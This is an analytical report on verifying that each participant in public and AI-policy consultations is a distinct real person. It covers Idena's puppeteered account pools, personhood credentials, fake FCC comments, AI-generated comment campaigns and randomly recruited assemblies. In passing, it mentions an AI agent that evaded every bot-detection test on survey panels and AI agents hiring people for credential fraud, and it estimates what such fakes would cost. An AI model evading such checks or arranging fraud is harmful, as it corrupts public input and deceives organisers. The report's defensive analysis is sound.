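As Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address at the same time, which suggested that one person held all their keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 people who were willing to take the test, or find others to take it, for payment in local currency. Some operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers, had modified the software so that the people solving the puzzles never saw the keys to the accounts they were verifying.

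Nobody measured what the puppeteers paid the people in their pools. An account earned about $2 to $14 per session, depending on the token's price, for perhaps half an hour of work. The researchers assumed that puppeteers paid at least the local wage, and estimated median hourly earnings at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where they had confirmed that such pools existed. At those rates, a puppeteer would have paid $1.09 for half an hour of work in Russia and kept $0.91 of a $2 reward. In Indonesia, the puppeteer would have paid $0.36 and kept $1.64.

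Because the reward was the same everywhere but wages varied, poorer people were the most profitable to recruit. This is an inference from national wages, since no one surveyed the people who took the tests. But it fits the places where pools are known to have operated, which also include Egypt. An operator there shared a video of children taking part, and the researchers couldn't tell whether he paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

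In March 2021 Idena stopped trying to suppress the pools and let them operate openly. A pool could now run one copy of the software for all its accounts, but it had only one vote regardless of its size. The change made pools visible and cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while people with their own independent account fell from 62% to 27%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

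| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Ohlhaver and her co-authors then examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In all 31, accounts acted in unison and passed their money to the operator, a sign that the operator held the keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, which left 23 separate operators. By May 2022 these 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and almost half the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts.

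Holding someone's key doesn't prove that the person was a puppet. Running the software was a nuisance, and some operators said they ran it as a service for willing customers. The researchers reply that nobody advertised such a service and no customers complained of being cheated, which would be odd if thousands of people had knowingly handed over their keys. Operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people to take the test. That share is well established, and the 40% is a reasonable inference. The 40% could also be too low, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools, which held about a fifth of the accounts.

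### Whether anyone bought votes

Before March 2021, an operator with 500 accounts could in principle cast 500 votes on changes to the network. After that, the large pools had hardly any votes, and independent users were able to pass new rules in May 2022 that made puppeteering less profitable. A pool could have regained its votes by splitting into separate accounts and waiting three sessions, but the researchers saw none do so. The operators wanted the rewards. Idena shows that one person can cheaply control the accounts of many verified humans, but there is no evidence that anyone used them to swing a decision.

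The same arrangement could still buy answers in an AI consultation. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 81 fake responses to raise support for a rule from 60% to 63%. Producing them with the AI agent that escaped every detection test would cost about $505. If 81 real people would each give a dictated answer for $2, the total would be $162, and no test for AI would catch them. The price could be higher in practice. Ohlhaver and her co-authors mention allegations that World IDs once sold for $30, and at that price the 81 answers would cost $2,430.

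Idena's solution was to count each pool as one voter, which worked because operators had a financial reason to register their pools. Someone secretly buying survey answers has no such reason. Idena also put warning watermarks on the puzzle screens, but they had little effect. Warnings do little to stop people who can't read them or only want the money, and an operator can replace anyone who quits.

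A more promising defence from election research is to make a bought vote impossible to check. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, calls a system receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted. Coercion resistance, a stronger property, lets voters cast the vote they want even if the buyer watches them or demands their credentials.

Ford (2026), in *Democratic Voting in DAOs*, describes one way to achieve this. Each person goes into a private booth and prints one real credential and some fakes. All of them appear to work, but only the real one counts, and only its owner knows which one that is. If a buyer pays $2 per credential and one in four of those on sale is real, each answer that counts costs $8, and 81 cost $648. In a user study, 96% of participants understood what the fakes were for, but only 53% said they would create one in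 real life.

An AI consultation could undo this protection by publishing what people write. A buyer could tell each seller to include an odd phrase in a comment, then look for it to confirm that the seller had complied. Using multiple-choice questions and publishing only the totals avoids this problem.

### Friends, videos and locked doors

Ford's booth adds to his older idea, the pseudonym party. People gather in a lobby before a deadline, when the organisers lock the entrance. Each person gets one token on the way out. If many venues do this at the same time, nobody can collect two tokens, and nobody has to give a name or let a machine scan their body. The Encointer project holds such gatherings in Zurich.

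A pseudonym party would suit someone with no papers who lives nearby and is free at the right hour. It would exclude many carers, shift workers and people who can't easily travel, and an undocumented migrant might worry that immigration officers are waiting outside. The organisers at each venue also have to be honest, since they could give extra tokens to friends.

Instead of a gathering, BrightID has users connect with people they know, and software analyses the pattern of connections to judge whether each account is likely to belong to a separate person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that friends can confirm that someone exists, but a person with two separate social circles may get a credential from each. Someone with few contacts may get none. In a review that Ide and Sharma quote, a BrightID user complained that it was hard to find people to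 connect with. Users who hadn't named contacts to help them recover a lost account had to start again.

Proof of Humanity combines vouching with a public challenge. An applicant submits a video of themselves and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Any member then has several days to dispute the application, and wins the deposit if an online court agrees. Applicants need no state document, but anyone can see their faces in the videos. That rules the system out for a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner, and the deposit is an obstacle for people without savings.

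### A credential that shows only that its holder is a person

BrightID and Proof of Humanity each carry out their own check. Adler, Hitzig and 30 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed separating the check from the services that rely on it. An issuer, such as a government, charity or company, confirms that someone is a real person and that it hasn't already given them a credential. The holder can then use the credential with any service that trusts the issuer. One possible use they list is collecting public views on the design of AI systems.

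A personhood credential system has two basic requirements. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, which expires or needs renewing so that stolen and sold ones stop working. Second, nobody can link a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services compare records. To prevent linking, the holder's phone can use the same kind of zero-knowledge proof and nullifier as World ID.

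The issuer still has to check that each applicant does not already hold a credential, and Adler and colleagues see three ways to do it: existing documents, biometrics or vouching. So a personhood credential may well depend on state papers. In one of their examples, a government gives a credential to everyone with a tax number. The organiser of a consultation would never see a name, but a person with no tax number would be no better off than with a passport check. That person might be worse off if many services required the same credential.

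The proposal acknowledges that credentials based on government IDs would be harder to get in some countries than in others, that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. It therefore recommends that issuers offer fallback routes and make sure people keep access when their citizenship or residence changes. It also suggests that services could require credentials only for optional extras. That would be harder in a consultation, where the main benefit is being counted. An organiser could publish the answers of people without credentials separately, but readers might take them less seriously.

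### The cost of a second issuer

Adler and his co-authors prefer several issuers to one. With a single issuer, people who object to its method must accept it or stay out, and the issuer gains a lot of power. If people can get as many credentials as they like, the credentials no longer limit anyone's influence. Several issuers, each giving one credential per person, fall between these extremes.

Accepting more issuers loosens the cap on how many times one person can answer. If an organiser accepts *k* issuers, one person can hold up to *k* credentials and answer *k* times. Because nobody can link the credentials, the organiser can't tell that the answers came from the same person.

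Whether this is worth it depends on how many people would answer more than once. In the earlier example of coverage bias, a check excluded 10% of the public, and a consultation reported 60% support for a rule when true support was 57%. Suppose that accepting three issuers instead of one cuts the excluded share to 2%, and that the people it brings in share the excluded group's 30% support. If everyone answers once, the consultation reports 57.6%. Now suppose 2% of participants use all three credentials to support the rule, adding two extra answers each:

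(0.576 + 2 × 0.02) / (1 + 2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.592

The result is 59.2%, which is still closer to the truth than the result with one issuer. The three issuers lose their advantage only when about 3% of participants cheat in this way. These figures are invented, but an organiser could do the same calculation with its own estimates.

Extra issuers also make it easier to collect bought answers. An attacker who wants 81 responses needs 81 people if there is one issuer, but 27 if there are three and each person enrols with all of them. The extra credentials would be unevenly spread. Someone with a passport, a good phone and an Orb nearby might hold three, while a stateless person holds one from a local charity. If everyone used every credential they had, the first person would count three times as much as the second.

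Adler and his co-authors suggest choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each give credentials only to their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone had already used that card with another issuer. This check wouldn't work for an issuer serving people without papers, who have no card to compare, so the cap is hardest to enforce at the issuers these people need most.

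Porcelli generalizes the limit to issuers that hand out different numbers of anonymous tokens per person. On any site, one person can appear to be at most as many visitors as the sum of the quotas of all the issuers the site accepts. For example, if a site accepts two issuers with a quota of one and a third with a quota of five, one person can appear to be seven visitors.

### What potential users said

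In October 2024, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, nearly all living in the United States, the UK or the EU. They recruited through social media and two survey panels, Prolific and CloudResearch, and paid $30 for a 90-minute interview. Participants watched a video explaining personhood credentials, discussed using them in six settings, including banking, social media and AI chatbots, and sketched their own designs.

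Participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profits. They liked unsupervised private companies least, although some accepted a company as the issuer for social media or chatbots. One participant didn't want a government credential for social media because it would add more surveillance. For chatbots, participants most often chose a phone number as the evidence behind a credential, ahead of an iris scan. A phone number is among the weakest proofs of uniqueness, so it might not be much use for making sure each person is counted only once when giving opinions about a chatbot.

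Several participants worried about how much power an issuer would have and what it would do with their data. One had heard of World ID and assumed that the company must keep something from the iris scan to recognise her later. Three participants wanted a single issuer, and three others wanted several.

One participant suggested a video call in which the applicant answers questions and shows the whole room, to prove that nobody else is controlling them. This might catch some puppeteers, but it would cause trouble for a blind applicant with a helper beside them.

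The study is useful for understanding people's reasons, but 23 interviews can't show how common each view is. The sample was also unusual, since 87% had a degree and 65% had a background in technology. All of them already used services that had verified them. People who can't pass such checks, or refuse to take them, might not put governments first.

### Attempts to build it

*TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a paper on a prototype for democratic decision-making, observes that proof of personhood has not yet been adopted on a large scale. World is a partial exception. Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed, and Ford still considers one person, one vote online a largely unsolved problem.

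The European Union is building some of the parts of a personhood credential system. EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet must hold identity data unique to its owner within that state. The European Commission has also urged member states to introduce an age-verification system by the end of the year, so that people can prove they are old enough for a website without identifying themselves to it.

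Porcelli proposes using the wallet to prove personhood. A person would show the wallet to one issuer, which would sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them. Websites could check that a token was valid but not whose it was. The limit wouldn't yet work, because current wallets let people delete the pseudonym that an issuer knows them by, create another, and collect a second set of tokens.

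Even a working limit of one token per person wouldn't stop people from renting out their tokens. Porcelli cites Idena as a warning, along with a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. Under the limit, anyone who rented out their token would at least have to give up their own place in the consultation.

The design also depends on the state, which Idena avoided. It excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a suitable personal device. It would probably exclude undocumented migrants in the EU too, since the wallets are for residents whom a member state has already identified. A government could also stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data.

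## Public comment without identity checks: the fake submissions to US regulators

US federal agencies propose about 3,700 rules a year and usually have to invite public comments on them. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the law doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify the names given. The online forms accept a comment from "Anonymous Anonymous", a single letter in each box or an invented address, according to a GAO passage quoted in Federal Times (2019). Someone who has no passport or can't take a selfie can comment as easily as anyone else, but a company can just as easily submit comments from supporters it has invented.

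Agencies must consider the relevant points in public comments, but they don't have to do what most commenters want. If someone challenges a rule in court, the agency has to show that it responded to every comment that raised a significant issue.

### Who wrote the net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

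| Source of the fakes | Comments | Position on repeal | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For | Real people, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old student in California | 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against | Invented |

Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers. They were supposed to offer people rewards such as gift cards for commenting, but instead copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One company used details that had been stolen by hackers and posted online. The attorney general found no evidence that the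 broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but she criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs.

Fluent, one of the six, was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Fluent and two others agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more settled in 2023 for a combined $615,000 or so.

The campaign cost about 50 cents per fake comment, compared with $6.23 per survey for the AI agent that escaped every detection test on the research panels. The student used automated software and did not need lead generators. A document-and-selfie check would have stopped both the campaign and the student, because neither had millions of passports and matching faces. A much lighter check might also have stopped most of the fake comments. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, reports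 that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments arrived within a single second. A limit on bulk submissions would have caught those.

The two sides' fakes were almost equal in number, so they pulled the overall count towards an even split, whatever the genuine commenters thought. Suppose only 10% of the roughly 4.2 million genuine commenters favoured repeal. By the formula for fake answers given earlier, a count of all the comments would have shown 41% in favour, because the fakes were 48% in favour and greatly outnumbered the genuine comments.

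### Harm without a vote

The FCC wasn't holding a vote, so in principle it could have ignored the fake comments. But they still harmed the people whose names the companies used, because a government website showed those people supporting a policy they may have opposed or never heard of. Herz notes in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* that some of the names belonged to dead people.

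The campaign's organisers also thought the number of comments would matter. Their internal documents describe a plan to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal by making it look as if many ordinary people supported it. The FCC had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived and might well have gone ahead without them. But an official who wants to do something unpopular can point to millions of supporters, and reporters and members of Congress may not know that they are invented.

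Fake comments also make genuine ones harder to find. Herz estimates that about 800,000 comments came from neither a computer nor a form letter, and FCC staff had to look for these among more than 20 million others.

Smaller cases of false attribution seem to be fairly common. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports a survey of people whose email addresses appeared on comments sent to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, 5% to 30% said they hadn't made the comment, and 48% to 87% confirmed they had. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey can't show how many of those were false.

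### The advice to agencies

A month after the New York findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations of its own. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) distinguishes three problems that the net neutrality case had mixed together:

- Mass comments arrive in large numbers, often with the same wording because a campaign group wrote the text. ACUS doesn't consider them a problem in themselves. Agencies should use software to group the copies and may publish a single example, but should include every copy in any total they report.
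- Computer-generated comments are ones whose content comes from software. Agencies should label them or store them separately where they can, and disclose any that they rely on.
- Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who didn't send them. Agencies should let that person have the comment removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline.

ACUS recommends only that agencies test whether a commenter is human, for example with Google's reCAPTCHA. It doesn't ask them to refuse anonymous comments or verify anyone's identity, and a footnote distinguishes these tests from technologies that "force commenters to prove their identities". This was a sensible compromise in 2021, but software can now pass such tests about as easily as people can, so they no longer do much to stop a determined campaign.

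The attorney general's recommendations also put the burden on organisers who submit thousands of comments, rather than on individuals who submit one. According to Axios, she wanted safeguards against automated bulk submissions and stronger laws against deceptive comments, and she wanted agencies to hold campaign groups responsible for what they send in other people's names.

Experts disagreed about how serious the problem was. ProMarket (2021) complained that the perspectives of the attorney general's report and a preliminary report for ACUS "could not be further apart." The researchers who advised ACUS argued in a 2022 article that fake and mass comments were not a crisis and that they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to the resulting rules. They may have been right at the time, but they wrote before ChatGPT, when only about 6% of the net neutrality comments were unique and software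 could easily group the rest. The advocacy group Free Press worried instead that agencies would start treating real people's form letters like fraud.

### Counting opinions and weighing reasons

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) took no position on whether agencies should care how many people support a view. Fake comments can do more damage when the number of supporters matters. If OpenAI asks whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument and reports that 60% of people said no, every duplicate response distorts that figure. But if someone tells a regulator that a face check rejects people who can't blink, the regulator can test the face check. Copies of the comment add nothing to the argument, and a false name doesn't make it wrong. ACUS accepts that an agency may rely on a comment it knows is falsely attributed, provided the agency publishes a version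 without the name.

Some evidence suggests that agencies weigh comments instead of counting them. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 12,243 specific requirements, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the EPA were counting comments as votes, it should have changed the requirements that people opposed more often than those they supported. It changed 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter had opposed and 68% of those that at least one had supported, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the changes were to requirements that nobody had commented on.

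The EPA changed 69% of the requirements that five or more people had commented on, compared with about 52% of the others. But the link was weaker and inconclusive among requirements within the same rule, so the difference may arise because controversial rules both attract comments and get rewritten.

Personal testimony is harder to treat as an argument. A woman who writes that software wrongly stopped her disability payments is offering evidence, and its value depends on whether this happened to her. ACUS warns that false attribution matters more when a commenter claims to know a situation first-hand. A language model can invent a thousand different stories like hers. An agency could require identity documents from everyone who tells one, but that would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience. Investigating the payment system would usually work better. Staff can find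 a real fault without knowing who reported it, and if a careful search finds none, confirming the commenter's identity wouldn't have helped much.

Some questions about AI values require counting people as well as weighing their reasons. Open comments could show a developer that a proposed chatbot rule would endanger people hiding from violent partners, but not whether most people would accept a more cautious chatbot. To learn that, the developer needs a sample in which each person counts once. The weighting in OpenAI's CoVal dataset is a compromise. A criterion's weight grows only slowly as more people rate it, but fake raters could still distort its average rating.

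### Gas heaters in Southern California

Members of the public tend to see commenting as a vote, while regulators value comments only for technical information, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. But some officials may also respond to the number of comments. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules setting fees for gas furnaces and water heaters. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board usually gets at most a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 against these rules, which it rejected seven to five.

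The comments came through CiviClick, a company that describes itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the district's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

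The five people who replied probably weren't a random sample, because people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply. Even if they were, three false attributions out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted over half a million people in the region, and if 4% of them agreed to send a message, there would be 20,000 genuine comments. It also isn't clear what the AI did. The company's website offers help with writing individual letters instead of repetitive form letters, so real people may have approved text that a machine wrote.

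The headline's claim that the comments swayed the decision is plausible but unproven. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people also joined the meeting, some to support the rules and others to complain about the cost. Nobody can say whether the emails changed two members' votes, which would have been enough to decide the result.

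In March 2026, state lawmakers asked for an investigation into whether anyone had sent false comments in constituents' names, according to CleanTechnica (2026). The district could have learned more by following up with a larger random sample. With about 400 replies, it could have estimated the rate of false attribution to within five percentage points, if most of the people it contacted answered. That would be far less intrusive than asking all 20,000 for identification.

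### Floods and sorting software

A flood of comments can also hide a good argument. Suppose 300 people comment on a rule about automated benefit decisions, and five of them describe a fault that nobody else has noticed. Staff can read all 300 comments. Then a campaign adds 20,000 messages, each worded differently so that software for finding duplicates misses them. If staff now read 500 comments chosen at random, they have about a 12% chance of seeing any of the five.

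Agencies are starting to use language models to sort comments, which can make the number of comments matter again in a process meant to weigh reasons. In the example, the five comments fall from 1.7% of the total to 0.02%, so a summary of the most common themes would leave them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 3,000 Americans' opinions on ten public questions and found that they systematically under-represented minority views, even without a flood of comments.

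The choice of model can also affect which arguments an agency sees. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what food shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. All four identified support or opposition correctly at least 92% of the time. But when the models named the main arguments themselves, one produced an average of 137 themes and another 237. One model might list a rare argument separately while another includes it in a broader category. An agency would miss this difference if it tested only whether its model could tell supporters from opponents.

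*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by issue, counting form letters as a sign of public interest but not as independent evidence. Separating these two uses is an improvement, but anyone with a list of names could still inflate the count of public interest. Staff could also use the software to find the comments least like the others and read those themselves, since a flood of comments repeating common views doesn't make an unusual argument less unusual.

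### Open consultations on AI

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) told people to give their name and asked for only one response per person or institution. People could reply by email or post, and the notice mentioned no identity check. The government later published 10,068 responses. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions but doesn't report how many. Organisations filed about 755, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and most of the rest came from individuals.

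An undocumented migrant could legally have answered, but the notice warned that the government might post responses online, and having a real name on a public website is risky for someone who fears deportation. Australia let people respond to its AI consultation anonymously. *Lost in Translation* (2025) counts 161 individual respondents, of whom 47, or 29%, gave no name. Some of them might have responded even if they had to give one, but the share is large enough to suggest that requiring a name deters some people even when nobody checks it.

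A consultation that weighs reasons can exclude people in another way, because it favours those who can write a long, technical submission. Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality in EPA rulemaking arises before the agency responds, in who can find and contest the requirement that affects them. Researchers looking for evidence can make this inequality worse. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) started with 13,698 comments on federal AI policy and excluded 10,452 whose attachments were under two pages, on the grounds that short comments seldom contain anything substantive. Individuals had written about 80% of the excluded comments. An agency using the same filter would discard form letters, but also a two-sentence comment from someone whose face the verification software can't recognise.

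## Recruiting in person: the Global Assembly, vouching and trusted referees

Open comment processes let in people without identity documents, but they also let companies add millions of invented supporters. An organiser who chooses whom to invite and then goes out to find them can still include people without documents, and nobody can sign up under many names because there are no open applications. The Global Assembly did this in 2021, when it brought 100 people from around the world together online to discuss climate change.

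### How the Global Assembly found its members

The organisers first randomly selected 100 points on the world map, using NASA population density data to make crowded areas more likely to be chosen (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States.

Near each point, the organisers looked for a host, such as a library, sports club or faith group. Each host was to find four to six candidates by stopping people on the street or knocking on doors. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers chose these methods to avoid favouring people who own a mobile phone or have a formal address. Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022) explains that they couldn't rely on censuses or electoral rolls, which are more likely to miss refugees, migrants, nomads and homeless people.

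The hosts found 675 candidates. A second draw picked one person from each point so that the 100 members together resembled the world's population in gender, age, schooling and opinion on climate change. None of the published steps involved checking an identity document.

The Global Assembly had no sign-up form where someone could enter a thousand false names. A candidate had to be near one of the 100 points, be noticed by the host and win a draw against about six others. The winner then spent 68 hours in video discussions over 11 weeks.

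This leaves the host as the weak point. A dishonest host could list only friends, so the draw would have to pick one of them, but each host could fill only one seat. To raise support for a rule from 60% to 63%, as in the earlier example, an attacker would need eight of the 100 hosts to cheat.

The assembly has so few members that chance distorts its percentages more than a few dishonest hosts would. If 60% of the world favours a rule, a fair draw of 100 people will usually include between 50 and 70 who favour it. An assembly of this size is better at producing recommendations and reasons than at measuring opinion.

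### Who took part

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the assembly using surveys, observation and 48 interviews. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent, but it openly reports failures. The interviews with members focused on disadvantaged people, so they don't show what a typical member experienced.

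The final group matched the world closely on the criteria the organisers had chosen, and few of its members would have been on an online survey panel. Half were women, and 32% had never attended school or had left before age 12. About 35% could not read and write fully, and most earned less than $10 a day, according to Participedia.

The breakdown doesn't include legal status, so these figures don't show whether any member was stateless or undocumented. Two of the points were in Bangladesh and one was in Myanmar, both home to many Rohingya, but the locations don't show who was chosen there.

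Simple arithmetic suggests what to expect. By the World Bank's count, up to about 400 million adults have no official ID, or roughly 7% of the world's adults. A fair draw of 100 would include about seven of them. UNHCR's figure of 4.5 million stateless people is only about 0.055% of the world's population, so the chance of drawing even one is

1 − (1 − 0.00055)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Removing the document check therefore isn't enough to bring a very small group into a small assembly, and the organiser would also have to reserve seats for it. The 2021 draw had a similar problem with the places most affected by climate change, since no point fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands.

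Few members seem to have dropped out. The organisers' session plans for the Global Assembly give the number of participants as 98, though that figure doesn't show how many sessions each person attended. Some members lost their connection during discussions, and one host said a member had lost interest as their schoolwork increased.

### Support and cost

The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* required hosts to keep supporting members after recruiting them. Hosts had to provide a device and an internet connection where needed, and a companion who could interpret and help with the software. If a member couldn't read, the host had to record the briefing material in a dialect the member understood.

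Some hosts did much more. One bought a member clothes for the first meeting because he felt uncomfortable appearing in his own. Others kept their offices open late for people with no internet at home.

These efforts couldn't remove every obstacle. Sessions took place in the late afternoon or evening, when going out was dangerous in some places. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked their interpreter to come to their home to avoid breaking the curfew. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In South Asia, a woman's brother-in-law complained to her husband that she was coming home too late.

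The assembly received nearly $1 million, or about $10,000 per member. Each place probably cost less than that, since the wider project also included local assemblies and work by artists. Each host was due to receive $3,500, including $700 for the member. Curato and colleagues report that the stipend was $600, or just under $9 per hour of discussion. They question whether equal pay was fair, because members in conflict zones or places with poor connections had to spend some of the money on equipment or a safe room.

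### Hosts as gatekeepers

The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, which would rule out the host's own friends. But some members described their hosts as friends, and others knew them from language courses or from working together in civil society groups.

Hosts had understandable reasons for breaking the rule. They had little time, and pandemic restrictions stopped many from knocking on doors. Some were based far from their assigned point. Others worked under authoritarian governments, where approaching strangers about an online political event is risky. A host in a Latin American city thought recruiting on the street was too dangerous: "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no."

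The second draw couldn't correct this. It could balance men and women or young and old, but if all the candidates at a point knew the host, so would the person selected. People with connections to community organisations had a better chance of getting in, and someone with no papers and few contacts may have had almost no chance. Curato and colleagues suggest that the distance rule may be impossible to follow in a community where everybody knows everybody. A host there could still record how they met each candidate, which would at least show how far the pool was from a random one.

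Members also depended on their hosts for money and information. The evaluators documented isolated cases of hosts not passing on reimbursements or members not receiving the full stipend. Members had no independent body to complain to. Veloso (2024), in *Democratic Innovations, Vital Experiences and Vulnerabilities*, concludes that the assembly was inclusive overall, but he traces some of the members' disadvantages to partners using their discretion without accountability. He had taken notes for the assembly and worked on its evaluation, so his account isn't independent of the evaluators' findings.

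Hosts who are well known locally may reassure people who fear an identity check. But the hosts had to obtain a signed agreement, proof of payment and photographs of the member. An undocumented migrant might see little difference between those records and a copy of a passport. An AI consultation could drop the photographs and let the host keep the only list of names, though its organiser would have to trust the host even more.

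### Getting into the room and being heard

English was the common language, so nearly two-thirds of the members needed an interpreter, and the quality of the interpreting varied. Some members spoke for a long time and heard their interpreter reduce it to a sentence. A member in South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that the man interpreting for a Hindi-speaking woman was giving opinions she hadn't expressed.

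The Rappler team had a related problem in its online and in-person discussions in the Philippines, where speech-recognition software worked poorly with local languages. Meeting in person can help include people who lack a good internet connection, which matters because OpenAI found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. But the views of people who attend in person can still be lost if the team analyses only what the software transcribed. For a small group, a bilingual notetaker would be more reliable.

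Before they were selected, 32% of the Global Assembly's members had said that climate change was not a global crisis. Yet when the evaluators analysed the small-group discussions, they found no climate denial. Members may have changed their minds as they learned more, or felt unable to disagree. Many treated the assembly as a class, with the facilitators as teachers and the experts as the main source of knowledge.

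The same could happen in an assembly on AI if developers supply most of the experts. People who arrived with doubts about chatbots might not express them, and the final recommendations would not show that anyone had doubts. Surveying participants privately before and after the discussions would help show whether they had been persuaded or had gone quiet.

### Later assemblies

A successor project ran an assembly on food and climate from January to March 2026. It again used a location lottery, local hosts and a balancing draw, but asked each host for five to ten candidates and cut the discussions to 42 hours, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. The project also gave people in the most climate-vulnerable countries a slightly better chance of selection. An organiser could use the same method to favour places where many people have no ID.

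The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that the 105 members came from more than 60 countries, compared with 49 in 2021, and produced 22 recommendations. After the first assembly, the organisers had hoped to work towards one with 1,000 people. At the 2021 cost per member, that would cost about $10 million.

No global assembly recruited in this way appears to have taken AI as its main subject. Some of the self-organised local meetings in the project's network are about AI, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Local assemblies*. Democracy Without Borders reports that two advocacy groups have proposed permanent citizens' assemblies within the United Nations, and that these might consider AI ethics.

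### Taiwan's random text messages

Taiwan used text messages rather than home visits to contact people at random for a consultation on AI. In March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent a survey to 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers through the government's official text-message service to ask how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information and deepfakes.

Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 1,760 people gave valid responses. Of the 447 people who discussed the questions online in 44 small groups, 436 stayed to the end and completed the surveys before and after the discussion. About 85% favoured stronger self-regulation by the platforms. About 89% wanted platforms to use new technology to check whether content was AI-generated, up 2.6 points from before the discussion.

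As with the Global Assembly, people couldn't volunteer, so an attacker would need to own many of the phone numbers that might be drawn. If 30 million numbers were in use and the attacker had 1,000 of them, about seven would get a text. If all seven replied and had the same chance of selection as other respondents, the attacker would get one or two of the 447 seats. Taking 7.5% of the seats would require about 20,000 numbers and more than 30 people to join the discussions.

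However, an attacker has more influence when few other people reply. Fewer than 1% of the texts produced a valid response, although some of the numbers were presumably not in use. Seven fake responses were 0.4% of the 1,760 received, but would have made no difference among 200,000 if everyone had replied. A higher response rate would reduce both the influence of fakes and the bias that arises when only interested people reply.

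Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says the selection mirrored the population by gender, education, place of residence and occupation. But 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners, who surely make up much less than a quarter of Taiwan's population. Their views may have been useful, but the combined percentages are a poor estimate of public opinion unless the analysts gave those groups less weight.

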